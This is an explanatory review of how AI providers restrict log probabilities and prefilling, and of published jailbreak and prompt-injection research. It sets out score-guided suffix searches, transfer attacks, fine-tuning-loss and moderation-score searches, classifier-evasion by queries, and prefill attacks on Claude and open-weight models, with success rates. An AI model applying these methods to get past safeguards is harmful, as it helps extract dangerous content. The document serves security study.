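For developers who want higher effort, OpenAI suggests adjusting the amount of reasoning, the answer's wordiness and its maximum length instead. These settings can replace temperature for some uses, but none of them provides the probability the model assigned to a token.

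A model with its reasoning turned off can still work through a problem in its visible answer. OpenAI recommends this and gives an example prompt that tells GPT-5.2 to think carefully and outline its steps. Those steps are ordinary output, so the API can return a log probability for each of their tokens. The rule therefore blocks log probabilities only for the reasoning that OpenAI hides and for any answer that follows it.

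For a time, requests for log probabilities also failed where the rule allowed them. A developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* had received log probabilities from GPT-5.2 until requests suddenly began to fail, and asked whether OpenAI had ended support. Another developer then tested several models at different settings. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per position, the most in that test. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex (a coding model) and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log probability and could also return one alternative, but requests for two or more failed.

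The failed requests returned code 500, which indicates a server error and suggests a fault rather than a deliberate restriction. When OpenAI refuses a setting on purpose, its API normally returns code 400 or 403 with an explanation. GPT-5.4 later accepted a request for 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed on the same request, so OpenAI probably repaired one model before the other.

The test also showed a simpler reason a developer might wrongly conclude that log probabilities were unavailable. In OpenAI's newer Responses interface, a developer must set the number of alternatives and separately ask the API to include log probabilities. A request that set only the number of alternatives succeeded but returned no log probabilities.

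### GPT-6 and the missing "none"

OpenAI kept the rule for GPT-6. Its *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities from any request whose effort isn't "none". According to a separate list of limitations, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support "none", and their lowest setting is "low", so neither model offers log probabilities.

The cheaper GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra support a reasoning effort of "none", so the restriction applies to the most capable models. A developer who upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol loses log probabilities. One who moves to GPT-6.1 Terra keeps them but has to turn reasoning off in each request, because that model's default effort is "medium".

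GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, appears to have the same limit. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported its release in November, two months after GPT-6 Astra's. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry based on OpenAI's model page, the API rejects requests that set the model's effort to "none". If OpenAI has kept the GPT-6 rule that log probabilities require effort "none", GPT-6.2 Astra can't return them either.

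OpenAI gives no reason for the rule in its guides to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 or GPT-6, and it doesn't explain why its strongest models can't run without reasoning. It may require reasoning only because the answers are better, in which case the older rule would remove log probabilities as a side effect.

### Google's quotas and reversals

Google offers Gemini to developers mainly through the Gemini API and Vertex AI, and has often treated log probabilities differently in the two. The Gemini API needs only a key, which developers can get from the AI Studio site. Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, requires a Google Cloud project.

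At first some developers could get only an average log probability. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, one of them wanted to know how confident Gemini was in particular entries of a long JSON answer, but found only examples that returned the mean for the whole output. That mean doesn't show which entries are doubtful. If nine tokens have a probability of 99% and one has 10%, the mean log probability is −0.24, the same as for ten tokens at 79% each.

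Gemini 1.5 Flash returned a value for each token, but the developer reached the daily limit after three requests. Others in the thread got unsupported-feature errors from 1.5 Pro, 1.5 Flash and an experimental version of 2.0 Flash. Someone using the finished version of 2.0 Flash got the feature to work but soon hit the quota too. Judging by the models mentioned, these messages date from around the end of 2024 and the start of 2025.

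Unlike a cap on alternatives, the daily quota left the numbers in each successful response detailed, but three requests a day were too few to build a product on or to run an attack that needed thousands. Google may have wanted to prevent either use, or may have lacked the capacity to offer an unfinished feature widely. Developers who hit the limit received an error message with instructions to remove the setting or try again the next day, but no explanation of why the limit existed.

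Google officially launched log probabilities on Vertex AI on 16 July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) demonstrates them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 1 to 20 alternatives for each token. In the first example, the model classifies a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as "Neutral" with a probability of 97.9% (a log probability of −0.0214), compared with 0.8% for "Positive" and 0.4% for "Negative".

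Dong, a developer relations engineer at Google, recommended using log probabilities to check a model's confidence, as OpenAI had, and to judge answers based on retrieved documents. In Dong's test, the average log probability of an answer was highest when the documents contained the relevant facts.

About three months later, the Gemini API stopped returning log probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers in the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that code that had worked the day before now produced an error, and one dated the change to 24 October. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite still returned log probabilities. Nobody in the thread could find an announcement of the change.

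The change removed log probabilities from only one of Google's two services. Another developer sent a request for Gemini 2.5 Pro through Vertex AI and still received them. The change would have been a weak security measure, since an attacker could switch to Vertex AI by setting up a cloud project. It could still have helped Google identify users or steer paying customers towards its business platform. A developer who had relied on the feature for almost a year said that access had already moved back and forth between the two services several times.

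In 2026 Google removed log probabilities from newer models on Vertex AI too. In the forum post *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported getting them from the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until both began to return errors on the same day. Hsiao's comparison of commercial models dates the removal to version 3.1 Pro, but the forum post suggests that Google switched the feature off for two models already in use.

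Another user in that thread guessed that the models were about to leave preview and said that Gemini 2.5 had just stopped working too. If so, the loss on 2.5 wasn't permanent for everyone. After Gemini 3.6 Flash was released, J_Kvt wrote in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that 2.5 Flash still returned log probabilities, while 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't on either service.

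J_Kvt asked Google whether this was a bug or a decision, and whether the feature would come back. Someone whose role isn't clear replied that the behaviour was "WAI" (working as intended) and confirmed that the 3.X models no longer returned log probabilities. They gave no reason and didn't say whether Google planned to restore the feature.

Google's newer Interactions API has no setting for log probabilities. LossFunctionary noticed the gap while moving a program from the older interface and reported it in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. A reply again called the omission intended, but this one explained that Google had simplified the new API by removing "candidates", so that developers received only the model's top output.

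In the older interface, each candidate is one complete answer and contains its log probabilities. When Google removed candidates, it also removed the place where developers had found these values. But each token in a single answer still has its own probability, and Google could have attached the log probabilities to that answer. The explanation therefore accounts for the new format better than it accounts for the missing log probabilities.

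LossFunctionary then found that the settings had also disappeared from the older interface in Google's software kit for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. The developer asked whether Google had deactivated log probabilities altogether but got no answer in the thread.

### Anthropic, xAI and the hosts of open models

According to Hsiao, Claude's API has never returned log probabilities. Their absence therefore can't have been a response to the model-stealing attack of late 2023 or to any later attack, and Anthropic isn't known to have explained it. The API succeeded without them, which may have made withdrawing log probabilities look less risky to Anthropic's competitors.

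xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took a more open approach. When Chauvin and colleagues tested OpenRouter, every available xAI model returned log probabilities, with a cap of eight per position. These included grok-4, a reasoning model, from which they collected values between July and October 2025.

Whether a DeepSeek model returns log probabilities depends on who runs it. The researchers briefly monitored one of DeepSeek's own endpoints, which returned log probabilities for the chat model V3.1. They got log probabilities for the reasoning model R1 from Crusoe, a cloud company that hosts it. R1's parameters are public, so any host can decide what to return.

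The same is true of other open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Versions of Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral all returned log probabilities through OpenRouter. A host has little to protect by withholding them, because anyone can run the model on rented hardware and read every logit, and the developer has already published the layer that an attacker might try to steal.

Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure capped log probabilities at 5 values, and every other provider except xAI capped them at 20. Azure's cap was lower than OpenAI's for the same OpenAI models. Fireworks mostly hosts models with public parameters, so a low cap doesn't by itself show that a provider fears an attack. It may only be meant to keep responses small.

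Most endpoints on OpenRouter did not offer log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues, whose paper was last revised in February 2026, sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 listed endpoints. Of the 710 that gave a valid response, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities on request. Many of the other 103 failed because of rate limits. The share across all 813 would be 20% if none of those 103 offered the feature and 33% if all of them did.

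This is a share of endpoints, so an open model with ten hosts counts ten times and a heavily used commercial model may count once. That makes it a poor measure of how much of the world's AI traffic comes with log probabilities. It does show that most hosts omit the feature even when their software could easily provide it.

Withdrawing log probabilities also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a provider changes a model. Chauvin and colleagues asked each endpoint for one token every hour and compared its average log probabilities from one day to the next. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint. Two methods that use only the model's text would cost $146 and $332, and both were worse at detecting small changes in a test on five open models.

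The researchers monitored 189 endpoints in this way and found 37 likely changes that the providers hadn't announced, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they contacted several of the companies, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Without log probabilities, the same check would need many more tokens and might miss a small update.

### What a log probability means after hidden reasoning

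There is a technical case for OpenAI's rule. When a model answers at once, the log probability of its first token describes a choice based on the prompt alone. A reasoning model first writes some reasoning, $r$, and then chooses an answer token, $y$, based on both the prompt, $x$, and that reasoning. Its overall probability of giving the answer is an average over everything it might have written first:

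$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

The API can't calculate this sum because there are too many possible pieces of reasoning. It could report only $P(y \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer given the reasoning that the model wrote this time.

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to answer A in 60% of attempts and to answer B in the other 40%, and the model then writes the answer it reached with 99% probability. Its overall probability of answering A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 59.8%. But on each attempt, a developer would see a probability of about 99% for whichever answer the reasoning reached. A program that sends doubtful cases to a person would flag neither answer for review. Asking the question 100 times and counting the answers would usually give an estimate within ten percentage points of the overall probability, but it would cost 100 times as much.

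Log probabilities after reasoning are thus a poor measure of confidence, but a provider can still return them. Google returned them for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers. xAI returned them for grok-4 and Crusoe for R1, although Chauvin and colleagues requested only one token, which could have been the start of the reasoning rather than the answer.

OpenAI's practice also weakens the argument. If a developer turns reasoning off and tells GPT-5.2 to outline its steps in the answer, the final tokens depend on those steps in the same way, yet the API returns their log probabilities. The developer can at least read those steps when interpreting the log probabilities. But gpt-5-chat, which didn't reason, apparently returned none. Google's history is even harder to explain this way, because the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models both reason, but only the Gemini 3 models lost the feature.

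Secrecy is a somewhat better explanation for OpenAI's rule. *Language Model Inversion* showed that log probabilities can help an attacker reconstruct a hidden prompt. A reasoning model's answer depends on its hidden reasoning much as it depends on a prompt, so the answer's log probabilities could reveal something about that reasoning. A provider that hides the reasoning, partly to make distillation harder, would then have a reason to withhold the log probabilities too.

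OpenAI doesn't mention this in its guides, and it would cover only part of the rule, because the same requests must also leave out temperature and top-p, which change how the model picks tokens but don't reveal probabilities.

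## What an attacker loses without log probabilities

Log probabilities let an attacker search for a working prompt by keeping each change that makes a compliant first token, such as "Sure", more likely. Most single changes help very little, so the attacker needs the log probabilities to detect the improvement. Twenty changes that each raise the odds of "Sure" by 30% multiply the odds by about 190, raising the probability from 0.1% to 16%. An attacker who could see only the model's answers would see almost none of that progress until the last few changes.

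An attacker who has the model's parameters can also calculate gradients to help choose which tokens to replace. Commercial APIs don't provide gradients, so an attacker using one must either try replacements at random or use an open-weight model to choose them and then check them against the target's log probabilities.

### Score-guided attacks on OpenAI's models

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, tried the random version on 50 harmful requests. They put each request into a handwritten prompt template, then altered a 25-token suffix for up to 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the answer 10 out of 10.

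| Model | Template alone | Template and search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0% | 100% |

In these results, the researchers started the search on harder requests from suffixes that had worked on easier ones. Without this step, the search had only a 50% success rate on Llama-2-Chat 7B.

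The template often accounted for much of the attack's success. On GPT-4o, the general template had a 0% success rate, and adding the search barely raised it. A template rewritten for that model reached 72% without search, so log probabilities account for at most 28 percentage points of the final success rate. On GPT-4 Turbo, however, the search added 68 percentage points.

OpenAI's cap of 20 log probabilities per position hardly mattered, because a suitable prompt could usually bring "Sure" into the top 20. The API's random variation at temperature zero was a bigger obstacle, so some apparent improvements weren't real.

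In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) reduced the guesswork by using an open-weight model, Vicuna-7B, as a proxy for the target. At each step, they used the proxy to choose 128 candidate suffixes and narrow them to 32, and sent only those 32 to the target. With a limit of 25,000 queries per request, they got harmful answers to 84% of 50 requests from one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74% from a newer one. Two of the researchers judged the answers by hand. The attack also reached 48% on Llama-2-7B, which had resisted earlier attacks and which they tested as if it were available only through OpenAI's API.

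A harder goal is to make a model produce an exact harmful sentence. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* describes an attack that did this on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Of 574 target sentences, it obtained 79.6% for at most 10 cents each and 86% for at most 20 cents. For 28% of the sentences, a prompt that just repeated the sentence was enough. The attack worked much better on short sentences, succeeding on 97.9% of those with up to 20 tokens, the length of the attacker's prompt. When the researchers doubled the prompt to 40 tokens, they obtained all 39 of the longer sentences that had failed, at an average of 41 cents each.

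PAL and the exact-sentence attack depended on the biased log probabilities that OpenAI withdrew in March 2024. Andriushchenko and colleagues considered both attacks ineffective after the withdrawal, although the slower search with logit bias alone remained possible. The random search for "Sure" didn't need logit bias, and it worked on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. A provider can block that search only by withholding log probabilities entirely.

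### Estimating a score by sampling

Without log probabilities, an attacker can estimate the chance of "Sure" by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers that start with it. Each answer need only be one token long. If the true probability is $p$, the number of draws needed for a relative standard error of $r$ is

$$N = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

For a probability of 0.01 and an error of 10%, this is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900 draws.

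| Probability of the token | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 1% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 |

A single call that returns log probabilities also gives an estimate of a token's probability, though it isn't exact either. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* found a standard deviation of 0.068 in the log probability of an eight-token target across 1,000 identical requests, or an error of about 7% in the probability. To match that precision by sampling, an attacker would need about 21,000 draws for a token with a probability of 1%.

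In January 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $1 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. With a 45-token prompt, about the length Sitawarin and colleagues used, 9,900 draws would have cost 47 cents. Scoring 1,000 candidates this way would have taken 9.9 million requests and cost about $465, compared with about 5 cents using log probabilities.

An attacker could often settle for less precision. Telling a probability of 1% from one of 2% takes only about 1,200 draws per prompt, if the difference has to be twice its standard error. But a search depends on detecting much smaller improvements, and telling 1% from 1.1% takes about 83,000 draws per prompt. The number of draws needed falls as the search makes "Sure" more likely, so it is highest at the beginning, when the model almost always refuses.

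Under a top-20 cap, an attacker can't see "Sure" rise from 500th place to 30th. They learn only an upper limit on its probability. If the 20 listed tokens have a combined probability of 99.5%, for example, "Sure" can't be above 0.5%.

### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, offer a general formula for what such signals are worth. Let $T$ be what the attacker wants to find out, such as whether an attack will succeed, and let $Z$ be what the API returns. The mutual information $I(Z;T)$ is the average number of bits that one response reveals about $T$. By their result, an attacker who accepts a failure probability of $\varepsilon$ needs at least

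$$N_{\min} = \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. For a failure probability of 1%, the numerator is about 6.6. If each response leaks 0.01 bits, the attacker needs about 660 queries, and if it leaks 0.1 bits, about 66.

The formula is more convincing as a scaling rule than as a strict minimum. A response that answered a yes-or-no question outright would leak one bit and end the search after one query, but the formula gives a minimum of seven.

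Kaneko and Baldwin tested the rule on seven models. Their attacks tried to extract harmful answers, hidden system prompts, or text that they had trained a model to forget. Attacks that saw only the answers needed about 1,000 queries. Logits reduced this to about 100, and visible reasoning to a few dozen. Attacks that adapted to each response followed the rule closely, so doubling the leaked information roughly halved the number of queries. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of instructions gained nothing from the logits because they didn't use them.

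These counts are rough averages over very different tasks, and the researchers stopped each attack at 2,000 queries. The model they label GPT-4 is gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model, and its "thinking" was ordinary text it wrote when they told it to think step by step. The tenfold saving from logits probably applies to other models better than the counts do.

Tenfold is also far less than the factor of 9,900 in the sampling calculation. An attacker who loses log probabilities doesn't have to reconstruct them, because the wording of a refusal may show why the model refused, which can't be recovered by counting first tokens.

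### Attacks that use only the answers

PAIR, the attack from *Twenty Queries*, uses this information by having a second model read each refusal and rewrite the prompt. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) develops several rewrites at once and drops the weaker ones. Sitawarin and colleagues compared TAP with their own score-guided attack:

| Target | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries per success | Cost per success |
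|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | TAP | 80% | 23 | $1.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | PAL | 84% | 2,800 | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | TAP | 58% | 29 | $1.68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | PAL | 74% | 6,100 | $0.88 |
| Llama-2-7B | TAP | 4% | 66 | $3.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | PAL | 48% | 10,700 | $1.54 |

TAP used less than a hundredth as many queries as PAL but cost more, mainly because it used GPT-4 to grade the answers. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, switching from PAL to TAP would have lowered an attacker's success rate by 4 to 16 percentage points. On Llama-2-7B, the attack would nearly have stopped working. The comparison is slightly uneven because the TAP success rates for Llama-2-7B and the 0613 model come from an earlier paper with a different scoring procedure. Sitawarin and colleagues also warned that removing log probabilities and logit bias would make the API much less useful.

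Recent models resist these attacks better, but some attacks still succeed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Claude models with up to 7,826 harmful requests per method, using only the text the models returned. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, voted that it was.

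| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial run) | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers | 0.2% | 0.04% | not run |

Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of its worse result.

Most successes came within the first one or two rewrites, and further attempts added little. A score-guided search instead builds up many small gains. Log probabilities might therefore help an attacker succeed on some requests where text-only attacks fail, but outsiders can't test this on Claude, whose API has never returned them. The figures in the table are a lower limit on what a better-informed attacker could do.

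Two other comparisons support the same conclusion, but with less evidence. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations, and against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one of five each. Only the GPT-5.2 success came from adapting to a refusal. The attacker model refused to write 3 of its 10 possible messages to Gemini, which may make Gemini look safer than it is. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares existing black-box attacks on six models and finds Claude Sonnet 4.5 considerably more resistant to most of them than GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and the others. Since black-box attacks work from a model's answers, Claude's resistance more likely comes from its training or filters than from its lack of log probabilities.

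A yes-or-no signal can be enough for an attacker who can send a very large number of requests. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) got past the safety classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 knowing only whether each request had been flagged. This took 660,000 queries ($330) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 800,000 queries ($210) for GPT-5. They used accounts exempt from bans, and so many flagged requests would probably have got an ordinary account closed.

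### Prompts transferred from other models

An attacker can also run the search on a model that returns log probabilities and send the result to one that doesn't. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent Claude models their template with a suffix they had developed on GPT-4. This succeeded on 100% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% to Claude 3 Haiku and 96% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on none to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. The template may account for part of this success, but Anthropic's decision to withhold log probabilities still gave limited protection while a competitor returned them.

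Attackers can still read every logit of an open-weight model, but prompts developed on one don't always work on other models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tests two attacks that use prompts developed this way. With the maximum number of queries, they succeeded on 9% and 13% of requests to GPT-4o, and on 44% and 2% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On the older GPT-3.5, both reached at least 94%. Andriushchenko and colleagues had reached 100% on GPT-4o using its log probabilities, which suggests that direct access helped a great deal, although differences in the requests and judges may account for some of the gap.

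Transfer works worst when the attacker wants an exact sentence. In one test from *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, prompts developed entirely on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model never produced the target sentence on the 7-billion-parameter version. Also checking candidates against the smaller model's log probabilities raised the success rate to 39%.

### Scores from other services

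A provider that withholds log probabilities may still reveal similar numbers elsewhere. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, found them in Google's fine-tuning service, which let developers train Gemini on their own examples. The service reported a training loss, a measure of how far the model was from giving the desired answer. An attacker could set the learning rate so low that training barely changed the model, then use the loss as a rough substitute for the log probability of that answer.

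The researchers used it for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The search works the same way as it does for a jailbreak, though the goal is different. They tested it on 40 cases, with GPT-4o judging the results, and repeated the search with random numbers in place of the loss.

| Model | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with training loss |
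|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The random search improved on the original because the researchers kept the best result from many attempts. Using the loss raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points on each model. It added only 3.5 points when they tried the prompts from Gemini 1.5 Flash on Gemini 2.0 Flash, with success rates of 89% with the loss and 85.5% without it.

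Each attack took 90 fine-tuning jobs, which ran for about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google didn't charge for fine-tuning, so all the attacks together cost less than $10.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate and required at least four examples per batch, so that an attacker could no longer match a loss to a single prompt. Google told the researchers it had restricted the settings their attack relied on, so this is one of the few restrictions with a stated security reason. The researchers warned that such limits also hurt ordinary developers, who sometimes need a low learning rate for stable training. OpenAI had raised its own minimum around January 2025, but the researchers hadn't reported anything to OpenAI and didn't know why it made the change.

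Moderation services can provide scores too. OpenAI's returned one for each category of harm, and *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* used these scores to find a suffix that hid harmful text from the filter. After 2,000 requests, the suffix got 99.2% of 554 sentences not used in the search past the filter. About a third of the full set had passed without a suffix.

### Which attacks become more expensive

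Withholding log probabilities most hinders attacks that need the model to produce a particular sentence, because neither rewriting the prompt nor transferring an attack from another model is a good substitute. It also hinders token-by-token searches for jailbreaks, but how much depends on what the attacker does next.

| Attack | Effect of withholding log probabilities |
|---|---|
| Exact harmful sentence | Removes the score; no cheap substitute in these tests |
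| Token-by-token search, with sampling instead | About 9,900 times as many calls per score at a probability of 1% |
| Adaptive attacks in general | About 10 times as many queries, by Kaneko and Baldwin's averages |
| Rewriting by another model | None |
| Handwritten templates | None |
| Transfer from an open-weight model | None |
| Search guided by training loss or moderation scores | None, unless the provider restricts those too |

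For most jailbreakers, the cheapest response is to switch to rewriting, so they usually end up with a lower success rate rather than a bill for thousands of samples. The drop in success rate was small against GPT-3.5 Turbo and nearly total against Llama-2-7B. Withholding log probabilities therefore helps a provider most when the model already resists rewriting and handwritten templates.

Log probabilities probably help an attacker less against reasoning models, because whether they comply is usually settled before the visible answer begins. The log probability of "Sure" would then tend to jump between very low and close to zero, instead of rising gradually as the prompt improved, so it would provide little guidance for a search.

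An attacker who can prefill the answer with "Sure" doesn't need a search at all.

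## How prefilling an answer gets past a refusal

Models usually settle whether to refuse in the first few tokens of an answer, and prefilling lets the attacker write those tokens. Normally the model draws its first token from $P_M(\cdot \mid x)$, where $M$ is the model and $x$ is the request. If the attacker supplies the first $k$ tokens, $\hat{y}_1$ to $\hat{y}_k$, the model's first choice comes at position $k+1$. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write this as

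$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

Prefilling changes only the text that the model continues, while the request and the model's parameters stay the same. The model rarely refuses when that text is already the start of a helpful answer.

In the three-token example, "Sure" had a probability of 11.4%. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time after opening with "Sure", and never after opening any other way. A plain request then succeeds about 10% of the time, and a request with "Sure" prefilled succeeds 90% of the time. If the developer trains the model until "Sure" has a probability of 0.1%, the plain request succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts, but the prefilled request still succeeds 90% of the time. To stop prefilling from working, the developer has to change what the model writes after "Sure".

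| Model | Chance of opening with "Sure" | Harmful answer after "Sure" | Success of plain request | Success with "Sure" prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.4% | 90% | 10.3% | 90% |
| Trained on the first token only | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 90% |
| Trained on later tokens too | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% | 5% |

### What developers use prefilling for

Honest developers also like prefilling because it guarantees how the answer begins. A model may not follow an instruction to write only JSON or to stay in character, but a prefilled brace or character's name is certain to appear. Anthropic promoted the feature as offering "better steerability", as quoted in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024).

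Safety researchers also use prefilling. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists tests that start a model partway through misconduct to see whether it continues, and experiments that alter a model's written reasoning. Some schemes for controlling an untrusted model also edit or replace its output. When a provider removes prefilling from its public API, some outside safety research becomes harder.

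### Why refusals depend on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. When they gave Meta's open-weight model Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI set, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

To measure the effect of those words, they prefilled similar ones in the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. Without a prefill, GPT-4 classified 68.6% of the base model's answers as harmful. When every answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

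Base models learn from ordinary text that people who apologise and decline don't usually go on to help. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to open with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested whether safety training does this. They gave the base and safety-trained versions of a model the same harmful answers and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

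The usual training methods do little to correct this. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse halfway through. Other methods reward or penalise the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, those answers almost never begin harmfully, so the model gets little training in how to stop partway through a harmful answer.

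The researchers then prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the start of harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. The attack success rate rose from near zero without a prefill to 42.1% with five tokens and 57.0% with forty, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the increase.

### Prefilling Claude in 2024

Claude was an obvious target among commercial models because its API offered prefilling, which OpenAI's and most others did not. Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't run their log-probability search on Claude, so they prefilled a sentence introducing the harmful answer. They tested the prefill with and without their handwritten template, using the same 50 requests as for OpenAI's models. They again counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 scored the answer 10 out of 10.

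| Model | Template alone | Prefill alone | Both | Both, up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 72% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 30% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 16% | 14% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 34% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 64% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

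The first three results for each model come from a single attempt per request. On Claude 3 Opus, the prefill accounted for nearly all the success. On Claude 3 Sonnet, neither the template nor the prefill worked well alone, but together they almost always succeeded. On Claude 2.0, the template was so effective that the prefill added nothing on the first attempt.

The suffixes developed on GPT-4 had failed on every request to Opus, even after 100 attempts, but prefilling worked on about three-quarters of the requests at the first try. Anthropic had withheld the log probabilities that would have guided an attacker, but it offered prefilling, which made them unnecessary.

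The results for Claude 2.1 are less reliable. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% success rate with 100 attempts, but found that GPT-4, acting as the judge, had given the top score to several harmless answers. In some of these, Claude had copied the template's numbered steps without filling in the placeholders. A simpler rule-based judge also counted such answers as successes. For single attempts with the template and prefill, it gave a success rate of 68%, compared with 14% from GPT-4.

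The two judges disagreed in the other direction on Claude 3 Haiku. With the prefill alone and up to ten attempts, GPT-4 counted 98% as successes and the simpler judge counted only 32%. Some of Haiku's harmful answers may have included apologies or warnings, and a judge that looks for refusal phrases would count those answers as failures.

### Open-weight and reasoning models

Nobody can switch off prefilling on an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model controls the text it continues. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 such models on ClearHarm, a set of 179 harmful requests that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They devised 23 kinds of prefilled opening and had an uncensored version of Gemma 3 write most of them, with five variants of each kind for every request.

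Two judge models scored the answers without seeing the prefilled openings. An attack counted as successful only if both judges found the answer harmful and one also rated it at least 4 out of 5 for usefulness to an attacker. As a control, the researchers sent each request 115 times without a prefill, to match the 115 prefilled attempts.

The best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and over 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. When the attacker could try all 23 kinds, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model. Some of this success didn't depend on prefilling, since DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests in the control. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

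Several openings now work better than a simple "Sure". Averaged over six recent models, a generic promise to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, while a promise that named the topic succeeded on 47.1%. Text that imitated an internal system message succeeded on 73.7%, and an invented academic citation about the topic succeeded on 67.5%. Openings that garbled the text, for example by reversing it, did poorly.

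With a reasoning model, the attacker can also prefill the reasoning that comes before the answer. In response, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically wrote the harmful content in their reasoning, then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues still counted this as a success because the content was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions. Anyone who runs the model can read the reasoning, but a provider that hides it would show the user only the refusal.

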